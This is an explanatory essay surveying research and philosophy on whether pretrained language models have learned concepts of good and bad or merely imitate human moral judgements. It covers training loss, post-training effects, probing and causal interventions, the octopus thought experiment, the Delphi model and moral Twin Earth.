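# Learned concepts of good and bad in pretrained language models: human values encoded or human judgements imitated

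## What it would mean for a language model to have learned "good" and "bad"

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program, given the start of a document, assigns high probability to the words that come next. The documents include novels, court rulings, product reviews, school reports and quarrels on web forums, and people pass judgement in nearly all of them. A program that predicts such text well will also predict the judgements well. When asked whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary, or whether a paragraph is badly written, a current model usually gives the answer most people would give.

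Researchers disagree about what a language model has learned when it can answer questions about good and bad sensibly. It may have learned which evaluative words tend to follow which descriptions. It may have formed a working concept of what people count as good that extends to cases nobody has written about. Or its internal workings may track goodness itself, or quality itself where the subject is a proof or a chair. Ordinary questions do little to separate these possibilities, because a model would be expected to answer sensibly in all three cases.

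### Pretraining and the loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in the text the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the standard term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained.

Training works by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Let p(y) be the share of cases in which token y really follows a given stretch of text, and q(y) the probability the model gives it. The average loss at that point is

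L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token the model expected costs almost nothing when it turns up, and a token the model thought nearly impossible costs a great deal.

The loss is lowest when q = p. To show this, we can split the loss into two parts, L = H(p) + KL(p‖q). The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true shares. Because ln x never exceeds x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the same result, that minimising the loss means learning to match the distribution of the data.

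Suppose the training text contains many accounts of a man who tells his dying mother, falsely, that her estranged brother has forgiven her. Of the writers, 70% call the lie wrong and 30% call it fine, and for simplicity these are the only two continuations. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats. A model that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01, or about 1.39 nats. Nearly all of that loss comes from the writers who call the lie fine, because the model's loss on each of their continuations is 4.6 nats. Even predicting 0.5 for each continuation gives a lower average loss, 0.69 nats.

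The loss rewards matching the spread of opinion, not settling whether the lie was wrong. If the 70% who call the lie wrong are mistaken, a model that detected the mistake and shifted its prediction towards "fine" would have a higher loss.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that the same pressure acts on whole answers as well as single tokens. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence across that set would reduce the loss, and the researchers argue that training should find such an easy improvement. In their tests, base models that gave one-word or one-sentence answers were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. But those questions were factual, and most writers answer factual questions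 correctly, so training a model to match the writers also pushes it to match the facts. For a contested moral question, the training data contains no standard of correctness other than the writers' own judgements.

The 70% in the example is a share of text, so it weights each person's judgement by how much they write. The model also predicts from everything earlier in the document. If the opening paragraphs show that the author is a hospice nurse, the relevant p is the split among people who write like hospice nurses, and a model that picks up on this lowers its loss.

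*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the target distribution as the frequency with which each token follows an exact string in the training data. For a short, common string such as "stealing is", a model could match the target by storing counts. A long description of a particular lie occurs once or never, so stored counts are not enough and the model has to generalise. It could do so crudely, by raising the probability of "wrong" after phrases like "behind her back", regardless of the rest of the description. It could also infer who did what to whom, who would object and on what grounds.

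Marks and colleagues argue for the richer route using a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been seeking it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with almost no chance of getting the job. Marks and colleagues argue that producing this continuation requires modelling both characters' beliefs, intentions and desires. The argument is good evidence that such a model would help with prediction, but weaker evidence about how the network reaches any particular verdict, because different mechanisms can achieve the same low loss. In the deathbed case, a store of phrases that happened to yield 0.7 and a detailed model of why people forgive white lies would both have a loss of 0.61 nats.

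### Post-training

A base model continues documents. Developers use post-training, usually in several stages, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that score well. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers as human raters would.

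Fine-tuning on human ratings teaches a model about good and bad directly, because raters prefer answers that are honest, polite and harmless. When an assistant condemns a deathbed lie, its judgement may come from the millions of web pages used in pretraining or from a few thousand graded dialogues. To find out what pretraining taught, researchers have to separate the two influences.

Post-training also changes the spread of answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 economic-opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to three base models and their post-trained versions. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base models' answers were closer to the human distribution in every comparison. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the average error was 0.25 to 0.27 for base models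 and 0.37 to 0.46 for post-trained ones, whose answers were concentrated on a few stock replies. But when asked to estimate how Americans had answered, the post-trained versions did better in two of the three pairs, so they still had knowledge of the disagreement that their individual answers failed to show. The base models were also imperfect, with a lower error than a guess of equal shares for every option in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The result q = p holds only when the loss on training text is at its minimum, and the people who wrote the text on the web are a different population from the Americans surveyed.

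Other comparisons give similar results. In *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human answers, base models did better on questions that divide people, and instruction-tuned models did better on questions where people agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that on real moral dilemmas, models match human judgements when consensus is high but don't reproduce the diversity of those judgements when consensus is low. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning hurts calibration even when it raises accuracy. An assistant's calling the deathbed lie wrong 99 times in 100 is therefore little evidence about whether its base model had learned 0.7.

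Even post-training with no moral content can disturb moral behaviour. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers started with a small model already trained further on compassionate text, then trained one version on coding and another on general helpfulness. The coding version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version on English questions about the treatment of animals.

Comparing a model's base and post-trained versions can help show which stage of training produced a pattern. As *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) explains, a pattern already present in the base model comes from pretraining, and one that appears only afterwards points to post-training. The study made this comparison with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the model from every stage of training. The base version already put 0.041 more probability on a rule-breaking option when the prompt had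 it act than when the prompt had it judge.

The inference is sound only if the base model has seen nothing resembling post-training, which is false for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The released "base" model has been through both. Findings on base models remain the best evidence about pretraining, but a base model may already have been trained on someone's idea of a good answer.

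### What "good" can pick out

The word "good" is a second source of confusion. Saying that a model has learned "good" could mean that it has learned how to handle words of praise, what people judge to be good, or what is good regardless of people's judgements.

People often use words of praise without judging something to be good. "Nice work", said to someone who has just dropped a tray of glasses, is not a compliment. David's lukewarm reference presumably contained only favourable words, but everyone who read it understood that he was not recommending Linda. The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished between using such words to prescribe and using them to describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, calling something a good example of its kind prescribes choosing it, and also describes it if people share standards for things of that kind. A listener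 can learn something about a chair from hearing it called good because people mostly want the same things from chairs.

Philosophers have long distinguished what people judge good from what is good. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on morality separates a descriptive use of the word, for what people consider good or bad, from a normative use, for what actually is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* makes the same distinction. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) reports that parts of Korea forbid all marriage between first cousins and Saudi Arabia permits it, while parts of south India forbid marrying the child of a parent's same-sex sibling but allow marrying the child of an opposite-sex one. A model could learn all of this as fact about people without forming any judgement about who, if anyone, is right. Moral realists hold that there are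 moral facts independent of what people think, so a whole community can be mistaken. A rival view holds that morality is whatever a community agrees on, in which case a model that had learned each community's agreements would have nothing left to learn about morality. Some of the dispute about language models is this older philosophical dispute, which no experiment on a model will settle.

Not all evaluation is moral. A kind act, a sound proof and a well-made chair are good in different ways, and the differences affect what one can test. Whether a proof is sound does not depend on how many readers it convinces, so a proof checker can show when readers have misjudged it. No instrument can do the same for a kind act. A chair is an intermediate case, because one can test whether it bears a person's weight, but its comfort and looks depend partly on the people who use it.

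In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach gave a reason to expect that no single scale of goodness could work for all three. If one person can see that a distant object is red and a colour-blind friend can see that it is a car, together they can establish that it is a red car. But nobody can establish that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car, because what "good" requires depends on the noun. A lock pick, for example, is good if it opens other people's doors.

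Language models sometimes mix moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had people and models rate sentences for grammar and, separately, for the morality of what the sentences described. People's two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but those of the model Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to an equally correct one about paying for clean water. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, also found overlap among different judgements of conduct, tracing verdicts on theft, rudeness and risky shortcuts to the same components.

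### Looking inside, and interfering

A model's answers alone leave many questions unresolved, so researchers also examine its activations. As the model reads, it computes a long list of these numbers at each layer for each token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern along which some property increases or decreases.

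Finding a direction for a property is simple. Cho and colleagues took 48 sentences about morally good actions and 48 about morally bad ones, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the bad average from the good one. The result, v = mean(good) − mean(bad), points from bad towards good. Multiplying a new sentence's activations h by v, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score for where the sentence falls along this direction. To check the direction, they scored hundreds of other scenarios and found that the scores correlated with human moral ratings.

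A probe is a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum of the model's activations, trained on labelled examples to identify which sentences describe good conduct. If it succeeds on sentences that were not in its training data, the activations must contain that information in some form.

A probe may detect information about goodness in a model's activations that the model itself does not use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to letters that make ripples on a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might decode a word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. Activations carry many traces of the input, and a probe is trained to use whichever ones improve its predictions. A probe for goodness might rely on "donated" appearing in the good examples and "counterfeit" in the bad ones. Researchers guard against the crudest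 version of this problem with control tasks, which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, assign random labels to words to see how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Even a probe that passes this test shows only a correlation, which is the main worry about probing in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction through causal intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, replacing h with h + αv. Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along the direction. Patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Ablation tests most directly whether the model relies on a direction. Steering hard enough along almost any direction will change the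 output, so a steering result needs a check that the model still produces sensible text.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that a probe can rely on largely different parts of a model's activations from those the model itself uses. They took a probe that reads from the activations whether a factual statement is true, and split the activations into thousands of simpler components. They then ranked the components by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's own answer of "true" or "false". Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still gave well-formed answers throughout, so the flips were not a sign of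 general damage.

Conversely, a model can represent more than its answers show. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models on statements with and without a negation. Probes could detect nearly perfectly whether a statement was true, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. On a different task, telling human-written from machine-written German, post-training made the answers worse on average, though probes still separated the texts well. A base model's poor moral judgements may therefore understate what it learned in pretraining. Laubrock studied truth and authorship, so whether the same holds for good and bad would need to be tested separately.

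### Three hypotheses and what they predict

According to the imitation hypothesis, a model has learned statistically which words of praise and blame go with which descriptions. Lu (2026) takes a similar view of current models in *Meta-ethics and AI*, arguing that their apparent moral judgements come from predicting the next token and involve no moral reasoning. According to the human-judgement hypothesis, the model has a concept of what people count as good, which is abstract enough to apply to new cases and is connected to the reasons people give. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) defend a view close to this one against what they call "moral mimicry".

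The goodness hypothesis goes further and holds that the model's internal evaluation follows what is actually good, or actually well made, even where people judge wrongly. Training could produce this even though the loss rewards only matching the writers, because writers' judgements can depend on real features of what they judge. For example, the best way to predict whether a mathematician will reject a proof may be to check the proof. If moral judgements also respond, however noisily, to something real, then representing it could be an efficient way to predict them.

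Rewording a case tests the imitation hypothesis most severely. If the model's verdicts depend on particular phrases, it should condemn a familiar wrong less strongly when the wrong is described in unfamiliar terms, and it should often miss a small edit that reverses the morality of an act but leaves the vocabulary alone. On the human-judgement hypothesis, the model's verdict should change when people's verdicts change, including when people are misled by a flattering description. Only the goodness hypothesis predicts that the model will keep the same verdict where wording misleads people. Failures are more informative here than successes, because a model that has learned enough patterns will correctly handle a good deal of rewording. This is one form of the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from a convincing copy of it by looking at answers alone.

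When cultures disagree, an imitator should follow the text it has seen most of. If asked in Korean about cousin marriage, it should give the verdict common in Korean text, and if asked in Arabic, a different one. If asked in English about an unfamiliar community, it should tend to give the verdict common among English speakers. A model with a concept of human judgement should distinguish the communities' views in any language, and should be able to infer from a community's other rules what its members would say about a case nobody has recorded. The goodness hypothesis allows for all of this and adds an evaluation of the practice itself that stays the same when the language changes. Such stability is weak evidence on its own, because a model that learned mostly from English could apply English speakers' opinions in every language.

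The imitation hypothesis predicts that the network contains many separate associations between descriptions and verdicts. An intervention that weakens "wrong" after descriptions of theft should have little effect on verdicts about cruelty, or about the same theft described in other words. The human-judgement hypothesis predicts a shared representation, so altering it should shift verdicts across many phrasings, along with the model's forecasts of who will object and what they will say. To support the goodness hypothesis separately, researchers would have to show that they can alter the model's estimate of what people will approve of independently of its estimate of what deserves approval. For example, they could take an invalid proof that most readers accept and test whether some intervention changes the model's assessment of its validity without changing its forecast of the readers' opinion.

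A model may have learned "good" and "bad" differently for different subjects. It could judge proofs by checking them, judge lies and cousin marriage by predicting human opinion, and have only stock phrases for judging a kind of chair that few people have written about.

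## The view that models only imitate talk about good and bad

Much of the support for the imitation hypothesis comes from an argument about language in general. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. Their examples are not about morality, but if the argument is right, it applies to "cruel" and "shoddy" as much as to any other word.

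### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or the movements of a signer's hands. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, so understanding someone means working out the intent from the expression. Intents concern things outside language. For example, a person who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. Text supplies only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a learner cannot work out the intents from any amount of it, just as a person who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

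Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the line and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because such replies followed similar messages before. The reply seems meaningful only because its reader supplies the meaning. When a bear attacks and the islander begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

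To adapt the story to morality, suppose the islander confesses to reading a diary that her friend left behind, and asks for forgiveness. The octopus has seen "of course" follow many apologies, so it sends "of course". It does not know what a diary is or why anyone would mind, so on Bender and Koller's account it has not forgiven her.

For "coconut", the missing link is sight and touch. For "wrong", it might be resentment, guilt, or simply having interests that other people can damage. Training text only describes these things. The argument is weaker for some other evaluations, such as judging a written proof, because the proof is itself text and a model that processes it has access to everything it is judging. The comfort of a chair is closer to the coconut case, since people judge it through their senses.

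Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, because people keep having new things to say and it would need to memorise infinitely many replies. A network that generalises does not have to memorise every reply. When Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They also expected a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub to be unable to run a program and report the result. Current assistants give sensible advice about bears and can often work out what a short program will print.

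The argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, so these successes do not refute it outright. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from tasks whose labels indicate how one text relates to another. Human ratings of answers arguably teach some meaning too, in which case the argument would properly apply only to base models. But even a base model's training text includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Base models have since learned to write working code without being equipped in this way, so the reply is hard to maintain.

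### Learning ethics from crowd verdicts

Another argument concerns what models can learn from moral verdicts in particular. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 to judge everyday conduct. Its developers trained it on short descriptions of situations, each paired with a crowd worker's verdict. Delphi seemed to grasp proportion. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong.

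Talat and colleagues argue that training Delphi on people's moral verdicts gives no reason to expect it to learn a concept of good and bad. This training minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so at best the model's probabilities will match the results of a poll of one population at one time. Delphi's situations came largely from Reddit. Where the source datasets describe the people who judged the situations, those people were overwhelmingly white and American. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to standard morality questionnaires tended to mirror the principles of the groups that had supplied the verdicts.

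The training data also mixed different standards. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and for drinking coffee if you're pregnant. Someone who understood these prohibitions would know that the first is religious and ends when a person leaves the church, while the second is medical and ends when the baby is born. The two verdicts are identical, so knowledge of this difference has to come from something other than the verdicts.

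Pooling many people's judgements sometimes gives a better answer than any one of them could. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the actual weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, have no answer that anyone can check. A moral realist would reject that premise but could still accept the conclusion, because averaging works when people's errors cancel out, and prejudice is an error that many people share. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on verdicts from those places could inherit it.

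The complaint about averaging applies more to how developers use a model than to what the model has learned. In the deathbed case, the dissenting 30% disappear only when someone makes the model give a single verdict. Mimicking a population is also compatible with the human-judgement hypothesis. Talat and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that verdicts could teach a model more than people's opinions, but they don't show that the model has learned only phrases.

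They also object to automating moral judgement at all, calling such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". Societies revise their moral views through argument, as they did over slavery, and nobody could argue with Delphi or hold it to account even if it scored perfectly.

### Accepting a verdict and seeing why it is right

Someone may reach a correct moral verdict without understanding why it is correct. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who hears from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong, believes her, and thinks no further about it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities, which include following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving that explanation in one's own words, and reaching the verdict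 oneself from the relevant facts. A person who understands can also do these things in similar cases. If Eleanor had grasped that the reason was animals' suffering, she could work out what to think about wool or lab-grown meat.

Everything a base model has learned about morality came from other people's words, but children also begin with testimony, and some of them come to understand morality. On Hills's account, understanding depends on what the learner can now do with the reasons. Delphi's crowd labels were mostly bare verdicts, like the friend's remark to Eleanor, whereas pretraining text also contains the arguments, excuses and complaints that people attach to their verdicts. A model trained on that text has at least had the material that understanding would require.

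Some of Hills's abilities are poor evidence of understanding in a language model. The web has many explanations of why lying is wrong, and a model trained to continue text should be good at producing another. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem. It is the starting point of their February 2026 paper in *Nature*, *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*.

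Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that competence means producing those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Impressive performance does not establish competence. Scientific American reported an experiment in which 900 people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The raters could see the advice but not how it was produced. May points out that models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them.

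The roadmap therefore calls for adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar questions designed so that guessing the expected answer fails. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own child's half-brother. *Moral evaluations*, a set of class slides by Moore and Gottlieb, shows how such a test could work. An infertile man and his wife want a child, and the man's father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. A system that reacts only to the family relationships will treat the two versions alike, even though only the first involves a serious betrayal.

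Adversarial tests of this sort have exposed imitation before. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Bender and Koller recount that its score fell to chance after other researchers added copies of the questions with one element negated, so that individual words no longer predicted the answer.

Avoiding a trap shows only that a model did not fail in that way, so the roadmap also calls for tests that confirm competence by showing that the right considerations produce the answer. May describes varying many details of a case, some relevant and others not. For example, a lie to one's spouse becomes acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference. The same method can check a model's explanations. Suppose a model's explanation for condemning the deathbed lie is that the mother could still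 have written to her brother. If the model still condemns the lie when the brother is already dead, that consideration was not producing the verdict.

Haas and colleagues also report that models sometimes gave directly opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for a short reply or offered multiple choices. This counts against the view that models have moral competence, but people are inconsistent too. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality and on paper. Greater inconsistency is stronger evidence against competence, and a fair test would measure it in people as well.

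Kilov, Hendy and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Discerning What Matters*, giving models and people new cases in which the morally important details lay among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than the people at picking out what mattered. Most earlier tests could not have found this, because they used cases with the important details already selected, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found when they surveyed 69 papers for *Beyond Verdicts*. By contrast, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses data from an existing benchmark and reaches a much more favourable conclusion. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a philosopher, says that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human. May himself doubts that current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

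### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Several philosophers reply to Bender and Koller that words can have meaning without the kind of contact with the world that the octopus lacked. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* starts with names. According to the causal theory of reference, which goes back to Saul Kripke, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because people once gave him that name and later speakers passed it on. A schoolchild who has picked up the name and thinks Aristotle was a Roman general is still referring to Aristotle, but is wrong about him. Koch argues that a language model can join this chain of speakers because training adjusts its use of a name to match that of people already in the chain. By the same reasoning, the octopus could refer to coconuts without seeing one.

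Kripke's speakers intend to use a name as the people they got it from did, which is difficult to apply to models because Koch assumes for the sake of argument that they have no mental states. Green explains in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Koch therefore weakens the requirement, so that a speaker need only have no intention to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets that condition automatically. Green finds this condition too weak. If a woman who had been talking about Barack Obama told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him, yet she would meet Koch's condition.

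Green reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A person can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some sense of its grammar but without knowing that it means "the dog barks". The words keep their usual meaning, so the speaker may even say something true. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. If dust happened to settle on a counter in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their ordinary meanings. His argument covers all vocabulary, whereas Koch's covers only names and certain general terms.

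If Green is right, "Stealing is wrong" means the same thing when a model writes it as when a person does. But this does little to weaken the imitation hypothesis, because Green's example of meaningful speech is someone who does not understand a word he is saying.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even the modest claim that models' words have meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people think she has said something false, although everyone around her can see the cricket bat and takes her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determines what she said. They extend the point to words like "tall", which is true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds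 and false if the comparison is with people in general. They argue that models lack such intentions, and that nothing therefore determines what the models' sentences mean.

"Good" seems especially vulnerable to this argument, because its standard depends on the noun it describes and often on the speaker's purpose. But a model seldom uses the word without context. If a locksmith asks whether a tool is a good lock pick, the question supplies the standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves set aside cases in which a model's output is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. They also argue more generally that every word needs a speaker's intentions to connect it with the conventions of a language, and someone who accepts that argument will not think it is enough for the prompt to supply a standard.

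*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) argues that a model could use words meaningfully even if it has no mental states, because words depend on a language that already exists. On this view, it is a mistake to look for meaning inside the model. Grindrod applies an account by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which divides the people who use a name into producers, whose dealings with the thing named keep the name attached to it, and consumers, who rely on the producers. On this account, models can be consumers but not producers, which is enough for talking about Aristotle. The position is harder to accept for "wrong", because a speaker who relied on other people for every application of the word would be in Eleanor's situation permanently.

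### "Good" on Twin Earth

Koch extends his account from names to "paradigm terms", which include words for natural kinds such as water. Moral philosophers have long asked whether "good" works the same way, and two thought experiments bear on the question.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, and that this was true even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry. An Earthling who says "Water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling who says "Water is XYZ" are both right, and they do not disagree.

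Inherited reference explains this case well. If engineers trained one language model on each planet's text, the first model's "water" would refer to H₂O and the second's to XYZ, because those are the liquids the writers were dealing with. This would be true even if neither model had any contact with the liquids.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment. In it, people on Earth apply "right" in response to how much an act benefits everyone affected, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply it in response to whether an act respects certain duties, such as keeping promises. Both peoples use the word to decide what to do, to praise and to blame. An Earthling says that it is right to break a promise in order to help more people, and a Moral Twin Earthling says that it is not. If "right", like "water", referred to whatever causes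 people to apply it, each would be correctly describing a different property and they would not be disagreeing. Most people who consider the case think that the two are disagreeing about what to do. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not get their meaning from whatever causes people to apply them. They favour noncognitivism, the view that moral language does something other than state facts, such as express attitudes.

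If engineers trained a model on each planet's text, one model's output would endorse breaking the promise and the other's would condemn it. The account that worked for "water" implies that both outputs are right. A model then could not inherit a moral mistake from the people who wrote its training text, because their mistakes would help determine what their moral words referred to. Yet Talat and colleagues were worried about exactly such inherited mistakes.

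Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, offers a way to hold that moral terms refer without accepting this consequence. He suggests that they refer to moral kinds, which are groupings that matter to moral theory rather than to natural science. People defer to chemists about what water really is, but they revise their views on what justice really is by thinking more about morality, not by deferring to any scientist. The Earthling and the Moral Twin Earthling can then be referring to the same moral kind, in which case at least one of them is wrong about it.

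Sayre-McCord gives two conditions for referring to a moral kind. The speaker's use of the word has to be causally responsive to actual instances of the kind, and the speaker has to be using the word to refer to whatever morally significant kind those instances belong to. A language model plausibly meets the first condition indirectly, because real cruelties led people to write about cruelty. The second is harder to establish. A person shows that she is using "unjust" in this way partly by changing her mind when she hears a good argument. A model may also change its answer after a good argument, but it may be reproducing how people in its training text concede points.

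If the noncognitivists are right, the imitation hypothesis looks stronger in one respect. A model that has no attitudes cannot express disapproval when it produces "That was cruel", even if its words mean what ours do. But the model would lack only the disapproval, because there would be no moral fact that people's judgements had captured and the model had missed.

### The reply that no performance could satisfy the sceptic

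Another reply, from the neurobiologist Gilestro in *The Mimicry Trap*, concerns how sceptics treat evidence in many disputes about intelligence. People begin convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have some capacity. When the being does something they would accept as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, they call it imitation and keep their conviction. Gilestro sees this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley, in the long resistance to evidence of intelligence in animals, and in arguments about language models.

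Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without paired translations. They write that if such models became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from form. But they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That could be true, but if they explained every success this way, no success could count against their conclusion.

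Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. It has to be something researchers could test for, and a sceptic should accept the same evidence in the case of a human or an animal. One example of a good test is an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the watching bees had their turn, they rolled the nearest ball, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. Copying the movement would have led them to the further ball, so their choice was evidence that they had learned something about the goal. A moral test of a model likewise needs a case in which copying the familiar verdict gives a different answer from applying the reason behind it.

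Gilestro's criticism mostly does not apply to the facsimile problem as Haas and colleagues present it, because they propose tests and May accepts that a future system might pass. Discounting answers that a model may have seen in training is not a double standard either, since a teacher would also give little credit to a student who had read the answers before the exam.

Gilestro's reply is also limited in scope. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, sets aside questions of consciousness and moral status, and says that very few of his claims apply to base models. Moral competence may require more than intelligence in this sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That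 usage is reasonable, since an adviser who cared about nobody would lack something morally important, however good the advice. But anyone who adopts it still has to explain what evidence would show that a system did care.

### Which versions of the view are testable

Researchers can test the claim that models match familiar phrases to familiar verdicts by rewording cases or tracing answers back to the training text. Either method can produce evidence against the claim.

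The claim that models do not respond to moral reasons is also testable, though most of the evidence so far comes from assistants, which may pass such tests because of post-training. To test a base model, researchers can give it two versions of a story that differ in a single detail and compare the probabilities it assigns to "wrong" as the next word. If, across many unfamiliar stories, removing consent changes the probability but changing Monday to Tuesday does not, then pretraining taught the model more than which phrases go together.

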